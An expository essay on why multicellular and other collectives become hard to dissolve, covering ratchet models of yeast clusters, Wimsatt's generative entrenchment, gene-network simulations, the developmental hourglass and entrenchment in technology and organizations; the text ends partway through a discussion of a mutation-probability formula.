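# Generative Entrenchment and Evolutionary Ratchets: Why Collective Organization Becomes Hard to Lose

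## What it means for a group to be hard to undo

A collective is a group of parts that live or work together as a unit. The parts may be cells, insects or, in some recent experiments, AI agents. Many living things are collectives whose parts descend from organisms that lived separately. An animal's cells descend from free-living single cells, and the bees of a hive descend from insects that nested alone. A collective is often easy to dissolve when it is young but can become very hard to dissolve as it ages.

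Reversion is the return to living or working alone, either by the parts of a collective or by their descendants. A solitary descendant of a collective lineage is a revertant. Several mechanisms could make reversion less advantageous or less frequent as changes accumulate. Biologists call such a mechanism a ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction.

### A cluster that one mutation makes

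Baker's yeast usually grows as single cells. Each cell pushes out a bud, which becomes a daughter cell and separates. A mutation, a heritable change in the DNA, can stop that separation. Libby, Conlin and colleagues recount in *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* (2016) that yeast evolved into clusters in two independent experiments, and both times the loss of one working gene, *ACE2*, was enough to produce them. In the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, mutations in a handful of genes affect the production of an extracellular glue, and lineages switch just as readily between sticky mats and single cells.

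Clusters that arise so easily should be just as easy to lose. Whether they are lost depends on fitness, the rate at which one type leaves descendants compared with its rivals. When types differ in fitness, the fitter one spreads by natural selection. A type's fitness depends on the conditions it lives in. The green alga *Desmodesmus subspicatus* forms colonies when it senses chemicals from *Daphnia*, a water flea that eats it. Colonies do better under grazing, but single cells displace them when the water flea is absent. Yeast clusters and *Pseudomonas* mats likewise have lower fitness than single cells once the conditions that favored grouping end.

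A simple cluster should eventually meet a change of this kind, and one mutation could then start a takeover by single cells. Yet multicellular life has arisen at least 25 times, and animals and plants persist. Some lineages did return to single cells, but in *Getting at the basics of multicellularity*, O'Malley finds fewer such returns than independent origins, which suggests that multicellularity is harder to lose than to gain. The count of returns may be too low, since a lineage that clustered briefly and then dissolved would leave little evidence. Even so, something kept animals and plants multicellular through changes that, on the laboratory evidence, should have broken up a simple cluster.

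### Four fitness values

A claim that a group has become hard to undo needs four numbers: the fitness of the grouped form and of the solitary form, each in conditions that favor groups and in conditions that favor solitary life. Showing that the group is fitter in one set of conditions is not enough, because the comparison may come out differently in the other. Libby and colleagues start their mathematical model from the simplest version, in which a form that suits the conditions has fitness 1 and the fitness of a form that does not is lower by *c*.

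| | Conditions that favor groups | Conditions that favor solitary life |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped cell | 1 | 1 − *c* |
| Solitary cell | 1 − *c* | 1 |

The model does not include the shape or size of clusters; each cell is either grouped or solitary. Cells reproduce at random, with probability proportional to their fitness. With *c* at 0.1, a cell that suits the conditions is about 11% more likely to divide next than one that does not.

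Nothing in this table makes groups hard to undo. The grouped form wins by *c* in one set of conditions and loses by the same amount in the other, so groups would come and go as conditions changed.

### Three obstacles to reversion

**Revertants do badly.** A revertant gets its chance when conditions favor solitary life, so the right-hand column matters most. Its advantage there is the solitary value minus the grouped value, which is *c* at the start. Now suppose that a mutation of size *s* helps a cell in the group and does equal harm to a cell that leaves. Under the model's rules, the grouped cell gains the full *s* where conditions favor groups and a fifth of it where they favor solitary life. In the right-hand column it therefore rises to 1 − *c* + *s*/5, while a revertant that carries the same mutation falls to 1 − *s*. The advantage of leaving shrinks to

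(1 − *s*) − (1 − *c* + *s*/5) = *c* − 6*s*/5.

With *c* at 0.1, the advantage of leaving disappears once such mutations add up to about 0.083, though cells can still leave. The average beneficial mutation in the model contributes about 0.029, so three average ones are enough. If the same mutations did not harm revertants, they would have to add up to 0.5. The model assumes that these mutations harm revertants as much as they help cells in the group. Libby and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are needed to find out how common such mutations are in real organisms.

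**Revertants seldom arise.** The table doesn't show how often a grouped cell gives rise to a solitary one. However well a revertant would do, it can't spread unless it first appears. If the chance of reversion is one in a thousand per cell birth, 100,000 births yield about 100 revertants, but at one in ten million they most likely yield none. The chance falls if reverting takes several mutations where one was once enough. It also falls if the lineage has lost a gene that the solitary form needs, since no ordinary mutation restores a whole gene.

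**The parts cannot survive alone.** Some magnetotactic bacteria, which orient themselves along magnetic fields, live as hollow balls of cells. O'Malley notes that their single cells are not viable and that they always reproduce as multicellular units. Both solitary values in the table have dropped to zero. Libby and colleagues treat this as the extreme case of cells losing fitness by leaving the group. That is arithmetically correct, but the case deserves a separate place because a cell that dies without dividing leaves no descendants for selection to act on. A revertant with low fitness leaves a few, and later mutations or better conditions may rescue them.

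Whether a cell can survive alone also depends on its surroundings. Yeast breaks down sucrose outside the cell into simpler sugars, which it then takes up. At low density, a cluster can live on the sugar its members release together, but a lone cell cannot grow. The lone cell can grow if it is given glucose, which it imports easily. A claim that a cell cannot live alone should therefore specify the environment.

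A lineage may face more than one of these obstacles, and each needs its own test. An experimenter can compete revertants against the group, count how often revertants arise, or isolate a part and see whether it survives.

Being hard to undo can also be a disadvantage. The slime mold *Dictyostelium discoideum* spends much of its life as separate amoebae, which gather into a multicellular slug when food runs out. The slug's spores can colonize a new place only by producing free-living amoebae again. A ratchet that locked *Dictyostelium* into either form would harm it.

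### Cheating is a separate problem

Much of the older work on threats to new collectives concerns internal conflict. A cheating part stays in the group and benefits from what the others provide without contributing. Cancer is the familiar example in animals, where one line of cells multiplies and harms the rest of the body. Many organisms limit such conflict by starting each generation from a single cell, which makes all the cells of a body genetically almost identical.

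A revertant leaves the group rather than exploiting it, so measures against cheating do not stop it. Suppose that every cell in the yeast cluster is genetically identical and none of them cheats. One mutation can still produce a solitary cell, and if conditions now favor solitary life, that cell's descendants will take over.

Both problems appear in the usual definition of a transition in individuality, in which independent individuals evolve into parts of a new one. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two conditions. Entities that could once replicate independently must replicate only as part of the larger unit, and the unit must have so little internal conflict that biologists can think of it as a single organism pursuing its own fitness.

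Real groups can meet only one of the two conditions, negligible conflict and mutual dependence. In the classification by West and colleagues, social aphids have negligible conflict but no mutual dependence, because the breeding females can still reproduce without their soldiers. Members of a *Melipona* bee colony depend on one another, but appreciable conflict remains. The level of conflict within a group is therefore poor evidence of how hard the group is to undo.

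### A group may persist for reasons unrelated to its origin

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, whose 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution* shaped this field, called one way in which a group becomes permanent "contingent irreversibility". A part that reproduces only inside a larger unit for many generations can lose its ability to reproduce alone. *Selfish rebels in a parliament of genes*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, illustrates this with mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in animal and plant cells. Their ancestors replicated independently, but a mitochondrion released into the wild today would die.

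The loss is "contingent" in that it can be an accident of a long stay, unrelated to the advantage that first brought the partners together. Even if that advantage vanished, the mitochondrion would still be unable to leave. A biologist therefore cannot infer why a group formed from what holds it together now, or why it lasted from how it formed.

Later theory separates the question of how a group forms from the question of why it lasts. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, follows the biologist Andrew Bourke in dividing a transition into the formation, maintenance and transformation of a group, though he concedes that these stages cannot yet be distinguished in every case. Division of labor, in which parts of one collective perform different tasks and share the results, shows why the order matters. West and colleagues argue that among members of one species,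 it should evolve only after a cooperative group exists. The benefit of having several cell types may therefore help keep a body together today without explaining why the first cells stayed attached. Partners from different species, however, can already be specialized when they join.

### Why removing outside support is the test

A group might persist simply because the conditions that produced it never went away. A scaffold is an outside condition that supplies what a collective cannot yet supply for itself. For example, when food occurs in small, separate patches, cells on the same patch share its fate, and patches whose cells send out more colonists leave more successors. Selection then acts among whole patches of cells, although nothing in the cells themselves binds them into groups.

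Endogenization happens when a collective starts producing for itself what the scaffold used to supply. To test for this in a model, Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, count a trait as endogenized if it remains evolutionarily stable after conditions return to what they were before the scaffold. A trait is evolutionarily stable if slightly different mutants cannot displace it. *Individuality Through Ecology* treats endogenization, more than the problem of cheats, as the main puzzle about new individuals.

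The model consists of patches of food and particles, such as cells, that live on them. A particle that feeds either duplicates or leaves to colonize an empty patch. When the food runs out, everything on the patch dies and the food returns. Large patches with 100 units of food are the ordinary state, and small patches with 20 units are the scaffold.

In one version of the model, each particle inherits a fixed chance of duplicating. Smaller patches select for a lower chance, but when the large patches return, the chance rises back to its old value. Nothing is endogenized, because the trait still depends on patch size.

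In another version, particles respond to whether other particles are present, according to an inherited trait that runs from 0 to 1. At 0.5 the presence of others makes no difference. At 1, which Doulcier and colleagues call perfect coordination, a particle always duplicates when it is alone and always leaves when it is not. On large patches the trait has two stable values, one near 0.41 and one at 1. Values between these do worse, and those near 0.66 do worst. A population that starts at 0.5 settles near 0.41. On small patches only perfect coordination is stable, so the scaffold moves the population past 0.66. The population stays coordinated if large patches return after that, but slides back if they return too soon. After intermediate periods on small patches, the outcome depends on when the right mutations occur.

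This dependence on past conditions is called hysteresis. In the model, it tends to disappear when a patch holds many particles, and perfectly coordinated groups contain only one or two particles at a time. The result therefore shows that endogenization is possible, but it does not explain how large bodies became stable.

As long as the patches stay small, both versions of the model show selection producing a trait that suits small patches. An observer could tell which trait will last only after the patches become large again. A suspected ratchet presents the same problem. A ratchet explains a group's persistence by changes in its parts, but while outside support continues, that support could also explain it. *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance of altruism in microbial populations* describes a case in which persistence depends entirely on outside support. Cells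 that reduce their own fitness for the good of their group take over only when severe nutrient shortage and dispersal act together. A sharp rise in the nutrient supply would let a mutant of the rival type displace them.

Removing the support may not clearly show whether a group has a ratchet. A weak ratchet may only delay the collapse, so Libby and colleagues recorded how long solitary cells took to reach 99% of the population after conditions began to favor them. A group may also survive the removal without a ratchet. In the model by Doulcier and colleagues, coordinated particles that evolved elsewhere and then spread to large patches outcompete their ancestors even there. They last because they are fitter in both sets of conditions, although no harm to solitary life has accumulated. To find a ratchet, an experimenter also has to test whether revertants do worse or arise less often than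 they would have when the group was young.

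## Generative entrenchment: why features that much depends on resist change

A group that lasts may acquire traits that work only in a group, such as guards that protect the other members or a way of reproducing that requires many members at once. If the members then separate, all of these traits fail. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt describes such dependence with the term "generative entrenchment", which is how much of a system depends on a given element, directly or indirectly. Wimsatt developed the idea mainly to explain why some features of embryos hardly change in evolution, but it applies wherever later features build on earlier ones.

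### Counting what lies downstream

In *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, Wimsatt and Schank (2004) draw an organism as a network. Each node is a part, process or event, with an arrow to every node it affects. Nodes can also lie outside the body, such as the change of seasons. One measure of a node's entrenchment is the number of other nodes that can be reached from it by following the arrows. This count treats every dependent node as equally important, and they deliberately leave room for other measures.

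In a hypothetical organism, element A supports B and C, B supports D and E, and C supports F. Suppose each dependent has a 0.9 chance of surviving a change upstream, whatever happens to the others.

| Element that changes | Elements downstream | Chance that all of them survive |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E, F | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 |
| B | D, E | 0.9² = 0.81 |
| C | F | 0.9 |
| D, E or F | none | 1 |

If A had fifty dependents, the chance would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. In Wimsatt and Schank's simplest models, the chance that a change improves the organism also falls exponentially with the number of dependents.

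This arithmetic is limited by its assumption that the dependents survive or fail independently. If D, E and F fail only when their own supporter fails, a change in A has to leave only B and C intact, and the chance that everything survives rises from 0.59 to 0.81. Even when the chance is 0.005, about 50 of 10,000 mutants with a change in A would keep all fifty dependents intact. Entrenchment therefore makes successful change rare, but a large population can still produce it.

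Wimsatt illustrates generative entrenchment with a combination lock adapted from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. *Organizational Development as Generative Entrenchment* (Moser and Smaldino, 2022) describes the lock as having ten wheels with ten positions each, where the correct position of each wheel depends on the wheels to its left. Solving it from left to right is easy because a click confirms each wheel. But turning the first wheel of a solved lock resets the correct positions of the other nine at random, and the chance that all nine are still correct is one in a billion. Turning the ninth wheel resets only the tenth, which has a one in ten chance of still being correct.

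Unlike the lock, which has a fixed number of wheels, organisms keep adding features. In his chapter in Love's *Conceptual Change in Biology* (2015), Wimsatt argues that small differences in entrenchment tend to grow. If a mutation adds a new feature that relies on A, changing A becomes more harmful. A is then more likely to stay as it is, and more features can come to rely on it. This feedback could make entrenchment work as a ratchet. A group-forming trait that was easy to lose at first would become harder to lose with each new feature that relied on it, even if the trait never changed.

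### Related ideas and the evidence from genes

The zoologist Rupert Riedl reached a similar view from anatomy in the 1970s. His term was burden, which *Riedl's burden and the body plan* (2010) defines as the hierarchically nested interdependence of an organism's characters. In the mammalian limb, one of his examples, successive layers of features became fixed as later ones came to depend on them. Riedl concluded that evolution has less and less freedom as characters become more interdependent. According to the 2010 review, this conclusion is too strong. Gene networks do have a nested structure like the one Riedl described, but most of their components appear easier to change than his theory implies.

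The evolutionary biologist Wallace Arthur started from the branching family tree that an animal's cells form as they divide, which he called a morphogenetic tree. A gene that acts in an early cell can affect all of that cell's descendants. In his scheme, however, how early a gene acts is only a rough guide to how much depends on it. A gene may act early but matter little to the adult because the cells descended from that point multiply slowly or die. Another gene may produce a signal that spreads to cells outside its own branch.

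Geneticists approached the same question through pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. Wimsatt's chapter cites a review of 7,180 genes in fruit fly species, which found that pleiotropy was widely associated with slow evolutionary change. The pattern also appears within a single protein. In 1972 R. E. Dickerson compared cytochrome c, which carries electrons, in 38 organisms. Some positions had the same amino acid in every organism, while others had as many as nine alternatives. The positions that varied little included those that hold the heme, the iron-containing group the protein needs to work.

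These comparisons support the idea, but the reasoning can become circular. Wimsatt and Schank observe that developmental geneticists commonly infer a gene's causal importance from its slow evolution, and its slow evolution from its importance. A biologist who judges a gene important because it evolves slowly cannot then cite that gene as evidence that important genes evolve slowly. To test the claim, biologists have to measure how much depends on a gene without relying on its rate of evolution, for instance by disabling the gene and recording what fails.

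### Simulations of gene control networks

Genes switch other genes on and off, forming a network of the kind that Wimsatt and Schank describe. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman had argued that selection could not preserve the detailed wiring of a large network against mutation. He simulated populations of 100 circuits, each with 20 genes and 20 connections. Mutations redirected each end of a connection at a rate of 0.005 per generation. Losing any correct connection reduced fitness by the same amount, 0.05. After 1,000 generations, mutation had replaced about 45% of the correct connections.

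Schank and Wimsatt (1987), in *Generative Entrenchment and Evolution*, built on Kauffman's work but dropped the assumption that every connection matters equally. In their model, the penalty for losing a connection grew with the number of genes downstream of it. With similar settings, their circuits lost about half of their correct connections, as Kauffman's had, but nearly all the lost connections had few genes downstream, even though the penalties for losing the others were not much larger.

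In a later model, Wimsatt and Schank used 100 circuits with 100 connections each. They divided the connections into five classes of 20, and losing a connection lowered fitness by 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 or 0.06, depending on its class. The possible reductions added up to 4, but any circuit whose reductions reached 1 had a fitness of zero and left no offspring. On average over ten runs of 2,000 generations, about 70% of all correct connections survived, compared with Kauffman's 50 to 55%.

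Connections whose loss carried a penalty of 0.02 or 0.03 declined throughout. Those with a penalty of 0.05 or 0.06 declined at first but recovered after about generation 50, and nearly every circuit ended up with them. The middle class of connections hovered between 76 and 80%.

The recovery happened because the minor losses made the major ones more serious. A loss of 0.05 removes 5% of a perfect circuit's fitness, but 10% if earlier losses have reduced that fitness to 0.5. As the minor connections disappeared, selection to keep the major ones grew stronger. But the population's average fitness fell to 10 or 11% of its starting value, so the population could persist only if each circuit could produce ten or more offspring.

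The simulations show that selection can preserve the important parts of a network while mutation erodes the rest. Neither model tests whether having more dependents makes an element more important to fitness, because Schank and Wimsatt assumed this in the first model and assigned the fitness losses directly in the later one. Finding out whether the assumption holds for a real organism requires experiments on that organism.

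### A collective as a network of dependencies

Wimsatt and Schank apply the idea to colonies as well as to bodies. Several species of army ants alternate between staying in one place and marching, in a cycle that lasts more than a month. Growing larvae and newly emerged workers agitate the adult workers through touch and chemicals, which helps set the colony in motion. The colony's cycle depends on these interactions, so the rules by which individual ants respond to one another become entrenched.

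The same reasoning applies to living together itself. Imagine a cluster of cells that stick to one another. At first nothing depends on the sticking, and a mutation that ends it removes only whatever advantage the cluster gained from its size. Later the outer cells evolve into a tough layer that keeps predators out. Neighboring cells begin to exchange signals that determine what each will become, and the cluster starts to reproduce by releasing packets of several cells. Defense, development and reproduction now all depend on the cells staying together, so a mutation that stops them from sticking damages all three.

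How much this matters for reversion depends on what the separated cells still need. A cell that leaves the cluster is in danger if predators are still present and the tough layer was its only protection, but it loses nothing by leaving the layer if the predators are gone. A solitary cell also does not need a way to release packets of cells, as long as it can still divide. If every group trait fails, the cluster is destroyed, but that alone does not prevent its cells from founding a solitary lineage.

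### Entrenchment and the ability to live alone

Entrenchment concerns what the whole loses when an upstream feature changes, while solitary capacity is what a part can still do without its partners. A collective can have high entrenchment while its parts keep their solitary capacity, or low entrenchment when its parts have lost it.

Gathering is highly entrenched in the slime mold *Dictyostelium*, because a mutation that prevented its amoebae from gathering would also prevent them from forming a slug and spores. But the amoebae have kept the ability to live alone, and they do so for much of their lives.

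By contrast, a yeast cluster that arose from a single mutation has no organization to lose and almost no entrenchment, because no later traits are built on it. Yet a lone cell still cannot grow at low density in sucrose. Similarly, a cell that lost the gene for making a nutrient its neighbors leak would then need neighbors, whether or not the group had evolved any joint defense or development.

Mitochondria, which cannot survive outside a cell, show both at once, because the cells around them depend on the energy they supply.

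Entrenchment and solitary capacity call for different experiments. To measure entrenchment, a biologist disables the feature that holds the group together and records which of the group's functions fail. To test solitary capacity, the biologist isolates a part and sees whether it can live alone. A disastrous result in the first experiment does not predict the result of the second. The distinction is especially important in organisms that grow from a single cell. If that cell carries a mutation that stops cells from sticking together, all its descendants will inherit the mutation and no body will form. The lineage will then end unless the loose cells can live alone.

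### Early stages that did change

The earliest stages of an embryo are quite variable between species, although they should vary least if early features are the ones that the most other features depend on. Wimsatt's theory had seemed to explain why related animals begin alike and diverge as they grow, a pattern noticed by the nineteenth-century embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer.

*Evolvability of body plans* (Galis, 2023) gives examples from gastrulation, the process in which the cells of a young embryo arrange themselves in layers. Cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish, have seven types of gastrulation. The process also differs sharply among insects, among bony fishes and among mammals. Within each large group, embryos then converge on a similar form at the phylotypic stage, when the organs begin to develop and most of the body plan takes shape. After that they diverge again. Biologists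 call this pattern the developmental hourglass.

The biologist Rudolf Raff described echinoderms, relatives of starfish, that develop directly into adults and have apparently lost an early stage, the larva, with little harm. Wimsatt considered this a serious counterexample, and it helped persuade him to look for features that reduce entrenchment.

Wimsatt and Schank suspect that early steps in development are entrenched within each lineage even though they differ between lineages. They point out that experimentally disturbing an early embryo does cause problems, but that related lineages may have many routes to nearly the same middle stage. This fits the hourglass pattern but doesn't explain how a lineage changed its route without disaster. Wimsatt and Schank concede that their models leave out several things that might explain it, including duplicate genes and the division of an embryo into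 semi-independent modules.

Galis favors an explanation that depends less on timing. At the phylotypic stage, midway through development, the precursors of many organs influence one another, so a change in one is likely to disturb others. There are fewer such influences earlier and more later, but most of the later ones stay within a module such as a limb or the heart. On this view, the phylotypic stage varies least because it has the most connections across the whole embryo.

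Her evidence includes the human neck, which normally has seven vertebrae, a number set in the embryo during this stage. When the number changes, the usual sign is a rib on the seventh vertebra or a reduced or missing first rib. About 90% of individuals with such changes are dead at birth, and many have defects of the heart, nervous system or other organs. Extra fingers or toes come with a similar death rate and are associated with at least 290 syndromes. The extra rib is probably a sign of wider disruption rather than the cause of death, since many different genetic faults can produce one, and in rodents so can many harmful chemicals. That still supports Galis's main point, because it means a change at this stage seldom comes alone.

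A rival theory holds that the middle stage stays the same because it is robust: its gene networks absorb mutations before they affect the body. Robustness predicts that mutations will have small or hidden effects, while dense connections predict large and widespread ones. In fruit flies, Galis and her colleagues found that slight shifts in the stripes of gene activity that mark out the body's segments had dramatic effects. This counts against robustness as the explanation for the whole stage, although one network within it may still be robust to some changes.

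The hourglass pattern weakens any argument that a feature is entrenched just because it is old. The first mechanism that held a group of cells together need not be the one that the most other features now depend on. Anyone who claims that this first mechanism is entrenched has to show what would fail without it.

### Spare copies and gradual replacement

Counting dependents also overstates how entrenched an element is if that element has a backup. Suppose the illustration above contains a second copy of A, and either copy can support B and C. Five elements still lie downstream of each copy, but changing one copy puts none of them at risk. Gene duplication can create this situation, leaving one copy free to change. The protection lasts only while both copies work, because if one decays, all five elements depend on the other again.

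A collective is harder to dissolve when more than one mechanism holds it together, even though each mechanism becomes easier to lose. If two kinds of glue hold cells together, a mutation can remove either one without separating them, and the cells return to living singly only if both are lost. A biologist who saw one glue disappear might wrongly conclude that living together was not entrenched.

Comparisons between distantly related species suggest that evolution often preserves a function while its components change. According to Wimsatt's chapter, fruit flies and vertebrates appear to share the core of a network that starts heart development. The components resemble each other in their roles, not in their gene sequences.

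Evolution can replace even a foundational feature if, during the change, something else supports the features that depend on it. Wimsatt and Schank's example is *bicoid*, a gene that acts early in the process that divides a fruit fly embryo into segments. It could have taken control of existing circuits, so the later steps kept working. The older controls then became redundant, and the lineage lost some of them. After that the change was irreversible, because the later steps had come to depend on *bicoid*.

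Replacements of this kind show that an entrenched mechanism can change, but not that a lineage can do without the function. Cells that replace one adhesive with another are still a collective. Raff's echinoderms are a closer parallel to reversion, since they lost a whole life stage and still reached adulthood. A collective could dissolve in a similar way if its members first acquired other ways to do what the group had done for them.

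Deep changes can also happen without a backup, but only under demanding conditions. Wimsatt and Schank ran a third model 100 times, with 248 connections per circuit and only ten circuits in each population. In one run, chance removed two of the eight most valuable connections within the first 100 generations. Mutation restored one after generation 400 and the other after generation 1,300. Populations in only three other runs lost and regained even one connection this valuable. The population survived the double loss because it was small and its circuits had not yet lost much else. The same losses could have been fatal a few hundred generations later.

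Arthur proposed that a variant with lower fitness than its rivals can establish itself in a small, isolated population if it reproduces enough to replace itself, and that later mutations can then compensate for its disadvantage. In support, Wimsatt cites simulations by Richard Lenski and colleagues in which about 40% of the successful lines of descent had passed through a temporary drop in fitness.

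Wimsatt and Schank argue that such events need not be frequent to appear in the fossil record, which can span 100 million generations. This is reasonable, but a theory that allows rare exceptions is hard to refute by finding one. Comparing rates of change is a better test. If the theory is right, elements with many dependents should change more slowly than elements with few, and the difference should be smaller where backups or modules reduce the dependence.

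### Skills, standards and organizations

*The role of generative entrenchment and robustness in the evolution of complexity* (2013) extends the argument to any evolutionary process that runs in repeated cycles, including cultural and technological evolution. In human culture, much of the dependence comes from learning. Wimsatt (2019), in *Articulating Babel*, notes that students need general chemistry before organic chemistry, and organic chemistry before biochemistry. Changing an early subject affects all the later ones that use it.

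Technical standards become entrenched because many products have to fit together. Metric and English screws have incompatible dimensions, so each type is fixed in the machinery built to use it. Two-digit years in software became entrenched in the same way. By the late 1990s, so many programs relied on them that switching to four digits took an enormous amount of reprogramming and new equipment. Programmers made the change because they knew the old format would fail in 2000. People can foresee a failure like this and rebuild everything that depends on the old standard, but natural selection cannot plan ahead.

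Wimsatt's example of a successful replacement is a family of IBM computers. The 709, released in 1958, could run programs written for the older 704. A year later IBM released the 7090, which used transistors in place of vacuum tubes. It ran six times faster at half the cost, but its logic was identical to that of the 709, so existing programs still worked. IBM had replaced the physical foundation and kept the function the software depended on.

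A culture can also lose a capacity for reasons other than entrenchment. In the fifteenth century, China's Ming dynasty destroyed its giant wooden ships and halted their construction for three generations. Such ships became hard to build again because nobody was left who knew how. This is more like a cell that has lost a gene than a standard that is hard to change because many products share it.

Moser and Smaldino apply entrenchment to organizations. Many organizations start small, and some begin with a flat structure in which members share decisions and nobody manages the others. Very few large organizations are flat, and very few, if any, old ones are. They argue that limits on how much information people can handle shape an organization's structure from the top down, and that later roles depend on the earlier structure and reinforce it. This would explain why organizations with very different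 purposes look alike.

They acknowledge other possible explanations. Founders may copy what they think an organization should look like, and organizations with unusual structures may fail more often. The scarcity of old, flat organizations fits these explanations as well as theirs. Their argument is theoretical, and it would be more convincing if someone counted how many jobs, rules and contracts depend on each early decision, then checked whether organizations reverse the decisions with many dependents less often. Even then, the result would apply to the organization and not to its members, since an employee may leave a company whose structure is almost impossible to change and do the same work elsewhere the next week.

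## Traits that help cells in groups and harm cells alone

A cell that leaves a cluster may be poorly equipped for life outside it, because its genes have changed in ways that suit only life in the cluster. In their 2014 paper *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity*, Libby and Ratcliff proposed that such changes could explain how early multicellular life lasted. They discuss the mats that *Pseudomonas* bacteria form, which give the cells better access to oxygen. Cells that make no glue save the resources needed to make it, and they tend to escape when the mat collapses, so selection can soon favor single cells again.

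A cluster could survive such a turn if its cells had acquired traits that raise their fitness in the group and lower it outside. As these traits accumulated, they would "ratchet cells into a group lifestyle, ultimately preventing unicellular reversion", according to a passage quoted by the Santa Fe Institute. Libby and Ratcliff also describe the traits as entrenching cells in group life, but they mean that the cells lose the ability to live alone, not that they are entrenched in Wimsatt's sense.

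The 2016 model by Libby and colleagues quantifies the proposal and distinguishes two processes. In a type 1 ratchet, traits that help cells in groups but harm cells alone accumulate, so revertants (cells that return to living alone) do worse. A type 2 ratchet involves changes that make revertants arise less often.

### How the model works

A simulated population starts with 100 cells, each either grouped or independent. When the population reaches 100,000, 100 cells drawn at random start the next round. Conditions favor one type or the other and can change between rounds. A cell may also switch type when it divides.

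On average, one division in a thousand produces a beneficial mutation. Growth from 100 cells to 100,000 takes 99,900 divisions, so about 100 such mutations arise per round. Most are lost at the next bottleneck, because each cell has a one in a thousand chance of getting through. A mutation is more likely to survive if it appears early in the round or makes its carriers divide faster, since more cells then carry it.

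Mutation sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/35, or about 0.029, so small mutations are more common than large ones. The table shows the fitness of a grouped cell that has gained one mutation of size *s*, and of a revertant descended from it. As before, *c* is the initial fitness loss from being the wrong type for the conditions.

| | Conditions that favor groups | Conditions that favor solitary life |
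|---|---|---|
| Grouped cell | 1 + *s* | 1 − *c* + *s*/5 |
| Revertant, no ratchet | 1 − *c* | 1 |
| Revertant, type 1 ratchet | 1 − *c* − *s* | 1 − *s* |

The ratchet helps the group in both columns. Where conditions favor groups, it raises the grouped cell's advantage over a revertant from *c* to *c* + 2*s*. If the mutation did not harm revertants, the advantage would rise only to *c* + *s*. Where conditions favor solitary life, the ratchet reduces the revertant's advantage by 1.2*s*, compared with only 0.2*s* without that harm.

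The model's ratchet also entrenches solitary life. An independent cell that adapts to solitary life gains *s* there, and its descendants lose *s* if they become grouped cells again. A long period of solitary conditions therefore makes it harder for groups to re-form.

### How many mutations close the gap

If the effects of successive mutations are additive, cancelling a solitary advantage of 0.1 takes three average mutations with the ratchet and 18 without it. Cancelling an advantage of 0.5 takes 15 with the ratchet and 88 without it.

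Fewer mutations may be enough in practice, because selection favors those larger than average. While the population grows a thousandfold, cells with an average mutation multiply about 1.2 times as much as their rivals, and cells with a mutation of size 0.1 multiply about twice as much. A single mutation of 0.083 can close a gap of 0.1, and about 5% of new mutations are at least that large. About five mutations of this size or larger should arise in every round, although the bottleneck will eliminate most of them.

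Partly closing the gap delays reversion. If one cell in a thousand were solitary when conditions began to favor solitary life, and the gap were still 0.1, solitary cells would make up 99% of the population after about 16 rounds, leaving aside chance and later mutations. One average ratchet mutation would lengthen this to about 24 rounds, and two to about 49. After three, solitary cells would have no advantage left, so selection would not make them the majority.

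In simulations by Libby and colleagues, the longer a population had lived in conditions that favored groups, the longer solitary cells took to reach 99% of the population afterwards. Without the ratchet, the length of that earlier period made little difference. The results varied widely with the number and size of the mutations that had spread, and groups in some runs lasted three to five times as long as the median. When enough mutations accumulated to make revertants less fit than grouped cells in both sets of conditions, some populations still contained grouped cells when the simulations ended after 300 rounds.

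When Libby and colleagues raised the initial gap from 0.1 to 0.5, the ratchet made no visible difference within the time they simulated. A type 1 ratchet therefore works best when cells initially gain little from leaving the group.

### Making revertants rarer

Producing solitary cells is wasteful while conditions favor groups. Libby and colleagues show this with a smaller model, in which every grouped cell divides at each step and its new cell is solitary with probability *p*. Solitary cells reproduce more slowly, by the cost *c*, and cannot rejoin the group. If *G* is the number of grouped cells and *I* the number of independent ones, the equations printed in Conlin (2018), in *Microbial evolution in changing environments*, simplify to

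next *G* = (2 − *p*)*G*

next *I* = (2 − *c*)*I* + *pG*.

When *c* is 0.1, one grouped cell leaves 1,024 cells after ten steps if it never produces solitary cells, 1,023 if the switching probability *p* is 0.001, and 936 if *p* is 0.1. Selection should therefore lower a high switching rate but have little effect on an already low one. In the full simulation, *p* evolved from 0.1 to about 0.001, whether *c* was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.9. This final value has no special meaning for living cells, because it depends partly on the population size and equals the rate that Libby and colleagues chose for mutations that alter switching.

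Direct selection for fewer revertants may therefore be very weak in yeast clusters, which revert by mutation. If fewer than one division in a thousand produces a revertant, preventing reversion altogether would increase the number of descendants after ten steps by no more than about 0.1%. A type 2 ratchet could still arise as a side effect if a mutation that is useful in the group also deletes a gene that solitary cells need, or adds a second bond between cells, so that separation takes two mutations. Libby and colleagues mention side effects as a possible route, but their simulation covers only direct selection.

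### How each ratchet promotes the other

Frequent switching can be useful if conditions alternate. Libby and colleagues considered a cycle of ten generations that favor groups followed by ten that favor solitary life, with a gap of 0.1 in each. Lineages grew fastest when about a fifth of new cells switched type, because some descendants then suited whatever conditions came next. According to the model's equations, such a lineage produces only about 1.4% more cells per cycle than one that never switches.

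A slight imbalance between the solitary and group advantages reverses the result. When Libby and colleagues reduced the solitary advantage to 0.07 and left the group advantage at 0.1, the best switching rate fell below one in a million. A single type 1 mutation of size 0.025, a little smaller than average, would cause that reduction. A type 1 ratchet can thus create new selection for a type 2 ratchet.

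Help in the other direction comes from the number of divisions. When fewer grouped cells switch, more divisions take place in grouped cells, and each division is another chance to gain a type 1 mutation. The 2016 paper gives a formula for the chance that at least one mutation as large as the gap *c* appears in *n* divisions, where *m* is the mutation rate and *λ* is 35. The exponent in the printed formula lacks a minus sign, which would make one of its terms greater than 1 even though that term is a probability. Corrected, the chance is

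1 − (1 − e^(−*λc*))^(*nm*).

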